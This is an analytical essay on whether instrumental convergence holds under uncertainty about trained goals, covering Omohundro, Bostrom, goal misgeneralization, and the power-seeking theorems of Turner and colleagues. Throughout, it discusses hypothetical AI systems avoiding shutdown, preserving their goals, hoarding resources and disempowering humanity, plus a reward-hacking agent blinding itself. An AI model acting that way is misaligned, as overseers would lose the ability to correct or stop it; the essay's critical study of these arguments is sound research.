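# Does instrumental convergence survive uncertainty about which goals training instills?

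## Two claims about AI goals and why they seem to conflict

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final aims will share many intermediate aims, such as survival, resources and power. Philosophers and computer scientists developed it mainly to think about artificial intelligence, and much of the worry that advanced AI systems might take control away from humanity depends on it. That worry is about systems that seek power themselves, not people who use AI to get power.

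The thesis depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help achieve something else. For example, one person saves money to sail around the world and another saves to put a child through college. Their final goals are unrelated, but both want money, and a stranger could have guessed that without knowing either plan.

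Many of the writers who expect AI systems to seek power also say that nobody can predict which final goals training will give those systems. These two claims seem to conflict, because predicting what a system will do to achieve its goals seems to require knowing what those goals are.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk from March 2008, illustrates the argument with a robot that takes whatever actions it expects to serve its goal of playing chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it will act to prevent that. The argument doesn't assume that the robot has fear or a survival instinct. Almost any system also has a reason to acquire more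 space, time, matter and free energy, because these resources help with almost any goal. Omohundro also expected systems that can modify themselves to become more like the rational agents of economics, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ever ending up better off.

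Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* and added a second thesis. The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no urge to file their tax returns, but they do it because it averts trouble whatever else they want from life.

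Bostrom meant the two theses to work together. If designers succeed in giving a system the goal they chose, anyone who knows that goal can predict something about the system. If engineers copy a human mind, the copy may keep the human's motives, which would also help predict its behavior. Bostrom intended the convergence thesis from the start for cases where neither kind of knowledge is available. It lets an observer predict some behavior while knowing "virtually nothing" about the final goals. It predicts that an agent will pursue survival or resources in some way, but not which steps it will take.

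### Why learned goals are hard to predict

Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, so by itself it gives no reason to expect strange goals. Bostrom noted that it leaves open how easy any of these combinations would be to build. The case for unpredictability comes from how developers now make AI systems. Any goals a modern system ends up with are a by-product of training, not written in by hand. Developers score its behavior, and the training process adjusts the system's internal numbers so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common.

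Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, a problem called misspecified reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The designers wanted healthy plants, but they rewarded something that only usually accompanies them. Writing a better reward seems the obvious remedy, though a laborious one.

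A better reward may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, as intended, but in every training level the coin was at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still cleared the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

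"Get the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the feedback favored neither. Reaching the end was a proxy goal, meaning that it went along with reward during training but was not what the designers wanted. The agent's behavior is an example of goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation despite correct training feedback. The experiment cannot show whether the agent wanted to reach the end in any rich sense or only had a habit of running right, because the behavior is the same either way. In the researchers' second game, the agent used keys to open chests, and during training the keys were only a means to that end. As Thorstad describes it, the agent came to value the keys themselves as well as the chests, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

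These are very simple agents, and Thorstad doubts that such errors will grow as systems become more capable. A model that has learned from text on nearly every subject can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research. It refused, and gave the right moral reasons. That is decent evidence that the model understands the objection, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the means. A system can know what people want without having the same goals, and a single question to a chatbot mostly tests what it knows. Still, Thorstad has a point about the direction of the evidence. Examples like CoinRun show that training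 can produce an unintended goal, but not how often it will or how far that goal will be from the intended one.

### One book, both claims

The best-known work to make both claims is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In a passage that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the preferences of a mature AI as "practically impossible to predict", however its makers trained it. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, also expects an enormous variety of final goals that researchers can neither foresee nor shape. It says instrumental goals are more predictable, just as drivers have many destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel sometimes. On this basis,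 MIRI's *The Problem* confidently predicts that smarter-than-human AI, if it arrives this decade, will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe".

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize and so have a stake in the matter, reply that the theory is unfalsifiable because it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about current systems. Yudkowsky and Soares explain current models' good behavior by saying that training pushed the models to sound friendly, so their friendliness is little evidence of what goes on inside, and many goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues compare this to being suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including poisoning, but the sinister ones are implausible without some specific sign of malice.

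The poisoner comparison is a good reply to anyone who treats a long list of possible motives as evidence, but it is less reassuring about AI. People can dismiss the poisoner because they know a great deal about what coworkers are like, whereas the two sides disagree about what AI systems are like. Testing is also difficult, because a system too weak to win a struggle with humanity would have no reason to start one, whatever it wanted. Its good conduct therefore fits the pessimistic theory about as well as the optimistic one. Researchers can still test parts of the pessimistic theory by training systems and looking at which goals emerge, or by giving a system a goal and watching whether it seeks power.

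In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow comes close to accusing Bostrom of inconsistency. Gallow observes that Bostrom urges humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. This becomes awkward when people argue that a superintelligence will take resources because the cost of doing so will be low for such a capable system. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the cost low makes a claim about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but a more capable agent is less likely to fail, and that lowers one part of the cost whatever the agent wants. What the agent gives up by succeeding still depends on its goals, however capable it is.

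Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general complaint in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the supplement, using the chess program Stockfish as an example. An ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves, since that would require playing as well as it does, but can easily predict that it will win. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* draws a similar line between easy and hard predictions when it discusses timing. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb in 1939 but could not have named the year of the first test.

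The chess example answers the claim that superintelligence is unpredictable in every respect, but it doesn't fully address uncertainty about goals. We know Stockfish is trying to win, even though we can't predict its moves. If we don't know a system's final goal, the same reasoning shows only that the system will probably achieve it, which could be harmless. The drivers are a better comparison because we don't know their destinations. But predicting that they will stop for fuel relies on knowing that cars have small tanks, people make many trips, and a stop adds little to the journey. Someone driving to the corner store and back doesn't need to stop for fuel.

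### What the prediction needs

The two claims are logically compatible, as a small example shows. Suppose training will give a system one of ten goals, all equally likely, and nine of the ten would lead it to take a certain action. Someone guessing the goal would then have a 10% chance of being right, but someone predicting that the system will take the action would have a 90% chance.

The example works because it supplies two things. It says how likely each goal is, and it says what a system with each goal would do. Change the first and the forecast changes with it. If training produces the tenth goal 70% of the time, nine of the ten possible goals still favor the action, and the chance of the action is only 30%. The general rule is the ordinary one for averaging over unknowns:

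P(seeks power) = Σ P(g | training) × P(seeks power | g, situation)

The sign Σ means "add up over every goal g", and the vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the goal distribution, which gives the probability of each goal that training might produce. The second is the probability that a system with a particular goal seeks power in a particular situation. Since agents usually care about several things at once, g is best read as the full set of an agent's final goals and their relative weights. The formula assumes that the system has goals stable enough to list, and that training affects its behavior only through those goals.

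A forecaster can therefore get by with quite rough knowledge. Suppose training produces some goal in a particular group with probability w, and a system with any goal in that group seeks power with probability at least p. The total probability of power-seeking is then at least w × p. If w is 95% and p is 90%, it is at least 85.5%, however the 95% is spread among the goals in the group. The forecaster doesn't need to know which of those goals is more likely, but does need some idea of how large w is, because if w might be close to zero, the bound guarantees almost nothing. The probabilities of different goals would stop mattering only if practically every possible goal favored power.

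Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI's preferences unpredictable, but also "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they describe caring about people in the right way as a narrow target, because flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to most problems. They can consistently hold that nobody can say which goal an AI will have and that the goal will almost certainly fall outside one small region. But the second claim is about what training does and needs its own support, because the share of conceivable goals that lie in that region doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one of them.

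Critics dispute this step in the argument. Barnett and colleagues argue that training acts on every parameter of a neural network, much as learning acts on a human brain, so its results are fairly predictable, just as someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, but says it is fair to worry that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, says the book barely defends a further assumption, that nobody can soon build a superintelligent system without giving it long-term goals. Some writers try to avoid the dispute by basing their predictions on the difficulty of the tasks AI systems will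 perform instead of on the systems' goals.

A system can also miss the narrow target without wanting power. Thorstad imagines one that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned by the usual definitions, but it is no cause for worry. The forecast depends on the goals that lead to power-seeking, and there may be far fewer of these than goals that don't quite match ours.

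### From useful to catastrophic

The second factor in the formula raises its own difficulty, because writers use "instrumental convergence" for claims of very different strength. Bostrom's statement contains two such claims. The first is about what would help an agent, and he presents it as "implying" the second, which is about what agents are likely to pursue. Gallow and Thorstad both separate these claims, and Thorstad adds a third that the argument for catastrophe requires.

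The weakest claim is the usefulness claim, that power would help achieve most final goals. The pursuit claim is that agents with most final goals will seek power despite its costs and risks. The catastrophic pursuit claim is that such agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

The usefulness claim is the easiest of the three to accept, and on some definitions of power it is trivial. If power just means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. Gallow points out that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if having them requires no sacrifice, yet no one predicts large numbers of robots carrying them. An agent also may not pursue something that would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take time that Gallow values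 more than the wealth, and would probably fail. What an agent will pursue depends on what it would have to give up, its chance of success and its alternatives.

In Thorstad's example, the drawback is instead harm to the agent's other goals. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a large gain and a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is why g has to stand for the whole package of goals. Robbery looks attractive if g includes only wanting money, but mostly not if g also includes caring about the people in the bank.

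A defender of convergence can correctly answer that a machine need not have any such scruples, since orthogonality allows for machines without them. But whether a machine will have them depends on the goal distribution, so reasoning about means alone can't settle the pursuit claim. Bostrom similarly concedes that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources forever to keep rechecking its count, but only if acquiring them had no relevant downside for the agent. He adds that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or with powerful competitors, may often find expansion not worth the effort.

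The step from seeking power to causing a catastrophe is even larger. Most people pursue some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants permanent control of the human race, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Some invented figures show how quickly the forecast can shrink. If power would be useful for goals that hold 90% of the probability in the goal distribution, and half of the systems with those goals would seek it, the chance of power-seeking is 45%. If one in ten of those seekers would go as far as disempowering humanity, the chance of that is 4.5%. Someone who thinks that capable systems rarely stop at moderate amounts of power will put the last fraction far higher, but has to argue for it separately, because evidence that power is useful is not enough to establish it.

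Thorstad suggests two kinds of misalignment that would give an AI system reason to disempower humans. The system might weigh the harm of disempowerment far too lightly, or it might value another goal so strongly that what it could realistically achieve would outweigh that harm. Thorstad judges that informal arguments have not shown that training is likely to produce either kind. Partly because these arguments failed to persuade skeptics, several researchers turned to theorems, trying to derive power-seeking from the mathematics of reward functions.

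## Theorems that count reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved the best known of these theorems. It considered every goal an agent might have in simplified worlds, and compared how many favor staying switched on and keeping options open with how many favor the opposite. If many more goals favor staying on and keeping options open, a forecaster seems able to predict power-seeking without knowing which goal training will produce.

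### Counting goals in a small world

Their worlds are finite Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems through rewards. Each world has a finite number of possible states and actions. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on that state and action. A reward function gives each state a number and stands for the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. If γ is 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's value, whereas an agent with γ near 1 is very patient.

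Suppose a robot is in a hallway. It can switch itself off for good, or walk into a library, a workshop or a kitchen. Once in a room, it can stay there or move to either of the other two in one step, but it can never go back to the hallway.

Each policy gives the robot a visit distribution, which is a list of how often it will be in each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the robot spends one step in the hallway, then switches itself off and stays off forever. The hallway's entry is 1, and the off state's entry is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1. A robot that walks into the library and stays there has the same list with "library" in place of "off". The value of a policy is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward.

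The visit distributions depend only on the layout of the world, not on what the agent wants, so Turner and colleagues treat the set of them as the agent's options. A robot that is switched off has one option. A robot in the library has many, but some never matter because no reward function makes them strictly best. For example, pacing between two rooms forever is never better than staying in whichever room has the higher reward.

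Suppose the robot cares only about its average reward over the long run, so it should go to the best place it can reach and stay there. The rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms in 24 ways. In 6 of them the off state gets the 10, so the robot does best to switch itself off. In the other 18 a room gets the 10, so the robot does best to avoid shutdown. Any four different numbers would give the same counts.

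The result can also depend on how much weight the robot gives to later rewards, which γ measures. If the library were the only way in, a robot with γ = 0 would compare only the library and the off state, so the 24 shufflings would split 12 to 12. In that layout, a majority against shutdown appears only when γ is above 0.

### What the theorems establish

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues call the set of all shufflings of a reward function its orbit. Under their definition, one option beats another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many shufflings strictly favor it as strictly favor the other. This is weaker than the everyday meaning, since an even split counts, but it avoids having to say which sets of reward values are likely. Whichever four reward values the robot has, the shufflings that favor shutdown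 never outnumber those that favor avoiding it.

The proof swaps the off state's reward with the library's in each shuffling that favors shutdown. The new shuffling favors the library, and different starting shufflings always give different results. So at least as many shufflings favor avoiding shutdown as favor it.

To connect options with power, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with so many plans, and someone tied to a chair has very little. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is:

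POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value an agent gets from state s onward if it follows the best policy for its goal. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over where it starts. E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The fraction in front converts the total to an average per future step by dividing it by the combined weight of those steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). Without the fraction, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. POWER is therefore how well an agent could expect to do from a given state if its goal were drawn at random from the chosen distribution.

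Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A robot that is switched off gets the off state's reward, which averages 1/2. A robot in one of the three rooms can choose the highest of three rewards, which averages 3/4. So the off state has a POWER of 1/2 and each room has a POWER of 3/4.

These figures depend on the distribution. Turner and colleagues note that if the only reward function considered rewards the off state, the off state has the highest POWER. They address this by shuffling the distribution in the same way as a single reward function and checking which state has higher POWER more often.

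The first main theorem is that, for most distributions, a state with more options has at least as much POWER as a state with fewer, however patient the agent is. State A counts as having more options than state B if some way of swapping state labels in pairs turns everything worth doing from B into something the agent could do from A.

The next theorem applies when two actions lead to separate parts of the world that the agent can reach only by choosing between those actions now. If the options after one action include a relabeled copy of the options after the other, then for most reward functions the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal.

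Exact copies are rare in complicated worlds, because every route through one part has to match a route through the other. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a further result for agents that care only about long-run average reward, for which only the places where they can end up matter. These agents tend not to end up in any one particular state, because there are others. This applies even to harmless states, so a robot will usually not spend eternity in the exact center of a room, although it may pass through. It can't pass through shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In Turner and colleagues' example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost is about to catch the player on the left. Most reward functions favor going right, because thousands of possible endings lie in that direction and only one lies to the left, even though most of those reward functions look nothing like the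 game's real score.

An action that gains more POWER need not be the best choice more often, so these results are not true by definition. Suppose one road leads to an inn, where a traveler can settle for good or walk on to a village with two houses to settle in. Another road goes straight to the village. With random rewards and a very patient traveler, the inn has a POWER of 3/4 and the village only 2/3, because the inn leaves three places to settle instead of two. But only the one in three travelers who like the inn best should take the road to it, since it is a detour for everyone else. Turner and colleagues prove the point in an appendix, using a small environment of this sort with the same figures.

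The example shows precisely how the usefulness claim differs from the pursuit claim. POWER measures how useful a position is on average across goals. Whether an agent should move to that position depends on how often the extra options are the ones it wants, and on what it gives up by moving.

Neither theorem establishes how likely each shuffling is. The robot's 18-to-6 split becomes a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown only if training is equally likely to produce each of the 24 shufflings. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shufflings may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to write a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

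Thorstad gives an example of how counting can mislead. A decent person meets an old woman at a crossing and could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. This person values helping most, but in 18 of the 24 ways to reassign those values among the four actions, one of the crimes ranks first. That count doesn't show that the old woman is in danger, because ordinary upbringing doesn't make all 24 assignments equally likely. Whether AI training makes them equally likely is a separate question.

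### Agents that don't choose perfectly

The theorems described so far assume that agents follow the best possible policy, which is a demanding assumption even for a very capable system. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so by the definition of POWER, anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues raise this problem and suggest a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

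Turner and Tadepalli (2022) took a different approach in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The swapping argument requires only a decision procedure whose choice switches from one set of outcomes to another when someone swaps its settings around, so the agent doesn't have to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure retargetable.

In one simple example from the paper, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or escape and end up with an apple or a cherry. The procedure that steers him has a setting from 1 to 6. He runs into the ghost at 1 and escapes at any other number. Nothing here resembles a goal or a plan, but swapping 1 with any other number turns death into survival, so five of the six settings keep him alive. The paper's "stubborn" procedure sends him into the ghost at every setting. No swap changes the outcome, so the procedure isn't retargetable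 and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also made the count more precise. If n different swaps each move the choice from one set of outcomes to another, and no two of them ever produce the same settings, then at least n times as many settings favor the second set. The robot in the hallway has three such swaps, one between the off state's reward and each room's reward, and three times as many shufflings go against shutdown as favor it (18 to 6).

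For learning systems, retargetability depends on ability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player collects items such as keys and swords from a series of rooms. DQN, a game-playing method, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for the items can't make it go elsewhere. Suppose a better method can get through three more rooms. If it stays in the first room because keys give more reward than swords, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to look for a sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general, because people can use a useful method for many different tasks. They suggest that the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn the complicated behavior needed to resist their designers.

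This is an improvement, since nobody will ever build a perfect optimizer but many people are trying to build systems they can direct at any task. But retargetability also helps developers, who don't pick settings blindly and can change them to turn a system away from power. The theorem gives reason to expect trouble only if developers can't tell which settings are safe, or if the goals that emerge bear little relation to the settings they chose. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI, and that an AI whose goals match human interests would be no cause for concern.

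The result also depends on what the rewards are attached to. Suppose the character in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder, which is one of its five possible first moves. If the settings attach rewards to the moves, four out of five shufflings of those rewards favor some other move, and the character usually dies. If they attach rewards to what happens a thousand steps later, most settings favor climbing down, because almost every outcome possible by then requires the character to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli discuss both kinds of count and regard retargeting over moves as less worrying but less useful. That seems right, but it means the forecast depends partly on a judgment about what kind of thing a trained system's goals will be about.

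### Dreamland

Thorstad turns this dependence into an objection. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that are each a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem about keeping options open now favors going in.

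Suppose Dreamland, which has nine states, replaces the robot's off state. Together with the three rooms, that makes twelve places to end up, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three-quarters of the shufflings. Before the replacement, it fell in one of the rooms in three-quarters of them.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a problem whether they accept this conclusion or reject it. If they accept it, the danger has an easy fix, since developers could teach their systems about Dreamland and most of them would enter it. If they reject it, the natural reason is that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer. But then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state among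 many loses its support.

Dreamland works only because the agent stays active inside it and can choose among its states. Drawing the off state as a million separate states would not have the same effect, because the theorems count options and a robot that is switched off can't choose among those states. Dreamland is therefore more than a trick of drawing, but this also makes Thorstad's fix less easy. An agent in Dreamland is confined but still running, so someone has to make sure that it can't get out.

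Defenders could also point out that the real world is much bigger than any Dreamland. An agent that stayed outside could still count sheep and do many other things, so the outside world would contain a copy of Dreamland, but Dreamland would not contain a copy of the outside world. If so, the count still favors staying out, and the easy fix fails. I would not base a forecast on this argument, though, because it still treats the number of available states as a guide to what an agent wants.

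The most promising reply is to agree that the agent would value the Dreamland states about equally, and to explain why. Real goals are usually about features of the world rather than individual states. An agent that wants diamonds finds none in Dreamland, so however many states Dreamland has, it is no better for the agent than being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli use goals like this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward depends on which items the player holds. If most goals are about things in the outside world, agents will tend to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, and showing this doesn't require shuffling rewards among states.

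This rescues the prediction, but it relies on an assumption about what agents want, which counting reward functions was supposed to make unnecessary. The assumption is plausible for a system that has learned to care about results in the world, but much less plausible for one that mainly wants to follow instructions or to finish its current task and stop.

### Power to do what?

Thorstad's other main complaint is about the word "power". People who worry about power-seeking AI usually mean power over people, whereas POWER is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales gains POWER by getting into a better position to save them. Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that an agent that values shutdown above everything else can even seek POWER by switching itself off.

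When a system avoids shutdown, people lose one kind of power, because its operators have less control over it. But this is much weaker than the catastrophic pursuit claim. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They acknowledge that they have no formal account of when seeking POWER disempowers others, and their model can't represent such disempowerment because it has only one agent with goals.

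An older theorem does deal with taking resources from others. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) modeled a universe divided into regions, one of which contains humanity. As Thorstad explains, they proved that an agent with no preferences about a region will strip that region of resources whenever doing so lets it achieve more elsewhere. An agent that does care about the region will still take its resources if it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans, which he does every morning because he cares little about them. How much the agent cares about the human region is an input to the model. If designers make the agent care enough, it will bring resources into that region from others instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected an agent's preferences to be unrelated to human ones, but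 their theorem doesn't show that.

### Turner's second thoughts

Alexander Turner, the lead author of both papers, has become one of their harshest critics, partly because of an online exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo told him that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. He argued that the optimal policy for a human would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and that a person who had it would probably be born already knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what real people do. In anything like the real world, finding the optimal policy would take infinite computing power.

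Turner compared his model to a physicist's spherical cow, a simplification to which important details can be added later. He also argued that an agent doesn't have to be perfect to see that staying on helps with most goals, since humans can see it, and that a superintelligent system could see it too. Ngo replied that the model's simplification was so extreme that it distorted the problem it was meant to describe.

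Turner had a point about shutdown specifically, since Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need infinite computation to work out that it can't play while switched off. But this reply doesn't address Ngo's other objection, that the goals a system might learn are very different from the reward functions people might use to train it. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules and only rarely learn to plan toward distant outcomes. If so, training on almost any reward function would produce systems that score well and never develop instrumental goals.

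Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that failing to listen had been a serious error. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his own blog post about the theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main reason was that the theorems treat the reward function as what the agent wants. In real training, reward is a number that controls how strongly training reinforces what the system has just done, and the system may never come to want it. The CoinRun agent, for example, got its reward for reaching the coin and learned to run to the end of the level. Shuffling the reward function therefore changes what the developers reinforce without necessarily changing what the system wants.

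In the same note, Turner credited his paper with Tadepalli for treating reward more realistically. But in his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly thought of AI systems as reward maximizers. In a footnote, he described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

None of this makes the mathematics wrong, and Turner has also said that the theorems may be informative about goals that a system represents internally and uses to make plans. We would then shuffle the system's own goals, and the 18-to-6 majority would be good evidence if training were about equally likely to produce any of the shufflings, but the theorems give no reason to think that it is. When Turner returned to power-seeking in a 2026 essay, he started from the tasks that AI systems perform instead of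 a count of reward functions.

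## What follows from complete ignorance of an agent's desires

A forecaster who has no idea which goals training will produce can still treat all goals alike and ask what rational agents would tend to do. Turner and colleagues did this for agents that collect rewards step by step. Two philosophers have since replaced the reward framework with decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that it is partly true but may not predict much.

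Both assume that agents maximize expected utility. Such an agent multiplies the value it places on each possible result of an action by that result's probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total.

### Random desires

Gallow gives each way the world could turn out, or "world", a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. A complete set of these numbers represents the agent's desires. To model ignorance of those desires, he makes three main assumptions. The expected value of the number is the same for every world, so no world is favored in advance. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as the same distance below it. And the numbers are independent, so an observer who learns how much the agent likes one world learns nothing about how much it likes another.

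The worlds are very detailed and include the agent's own choices, so two different actions never lead to exactly the same world. Gallow thinks a fair test should allow for an agent's preferences about what it does. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi could take a break to turn humanity's atoms to other uses, but it might prefer not to stop calculating.

His central result is that random desires are equally likely to favor either of any two actions. If a set of desires favors action A over action B, we can reverse it by moving the strength of each desire the same distance to the other side of the expected value. The agent then dislikes what it liked, so it favors B. The assumptions make the reversed desires exactly as likely as the originals. This holds however different the actions are, so an agent that can only seize a power station or dance the Macarena is equally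 likely to favor either.

With three or more actions to choose from, an action has to beat all its rivals to be chosen. Gallow proves that each of n actions has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being the best, which is 25% for three actions, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten. An action that has beaten one rival probably has a high value, so its chance of beating the next is at least a half, and multiplying the halves gives the formula. The true chance can be much higher than these minimums. If ten actions were equally likely to be best, each would have a 10% chance.

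Some actions do better than others. Suppose the numbers all follow the same bell curve. Two of three actions each lead to one particular world for certain, and the third leads to one of two other worlds on the toss of a coin. The value of the coin toss is the average of two numbers, and averages tend to be less extreme than single numbers. The best of three options usually has an extreme value, so the coin toss is best only about 30% of the time, against 35% for each of the others. In general, the chance that an agent chooses A rises with the quantity

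‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

Here P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A, and Σ adds up the squares of these probabilities over all worlds. An action with a guaranteed outcome scores 1, and one that amounts to a fair coin toss scores about 0.71. Gallow calls this a bias toward leaving less up to chance.

He doubts that this bias supports Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. An agent that improves its own reasoning may find it harder to foresee what it will do afterward. A new and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by staying alive than by ending its life. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to eliminate them would depend on how they responded. The bias can also make one choice more likely than another without making it likely, just as people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034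 but rarely pick either.

Gallow finds a second bias, toward keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or take on new desires that will make it choose a. There are three possible worlds: it keeps its desires and gets a, it keeps them and gets b, or it changes them and gets a. It should change its desires only if it likes the third world best. If the values it assigns to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, that happens a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, at least in decisions like this one.

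### More choices, but not always survival

The third bias is toward having more choices later. In a game that Gallow calls Take or Wait, an agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and the agent has no reason to expect any particular one to be the best, it should take the first prize only one time in five.

The bias is towards waiting whether the agent is resolute or sophisticated, though the reasoning differs. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and four of the five plans begin by waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose on each later day and takes that into account now, so it waits unless the first prize is better than each of the other four.

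Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that this is not a bias toward survival, even though dead agents make no choices. At each stage the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for at most five rounds. The agent then has six possible plans, since it can aim to pull the trigger anywhere from zero to five times. If it is equally likely to adopt any of them, it has a five-in-six chance of pulling the trigger at least once and about a one-in-three chance of dying. Pulling the trigger makes more later choices possible, though it doesn't guarantee them. A sophisticated agent is less likely to play than a resolute one, but the bias remains.

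The example works because the safe option ends the game. Usually it is death that ends an agent's choices, and an agent with an open future gets more of them by staying alive. A defender of convergence could fairly say that situations like this game are rare. But that depends on which situations AI systems will face, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those. His negative verdict on survival therefore rests partly on his refusal to assume anything about the agent's circumstances. Bostrom's thesis was about a wide range of goals and situations, so testing it under complete ignorance of both is stricter than what he proposed.

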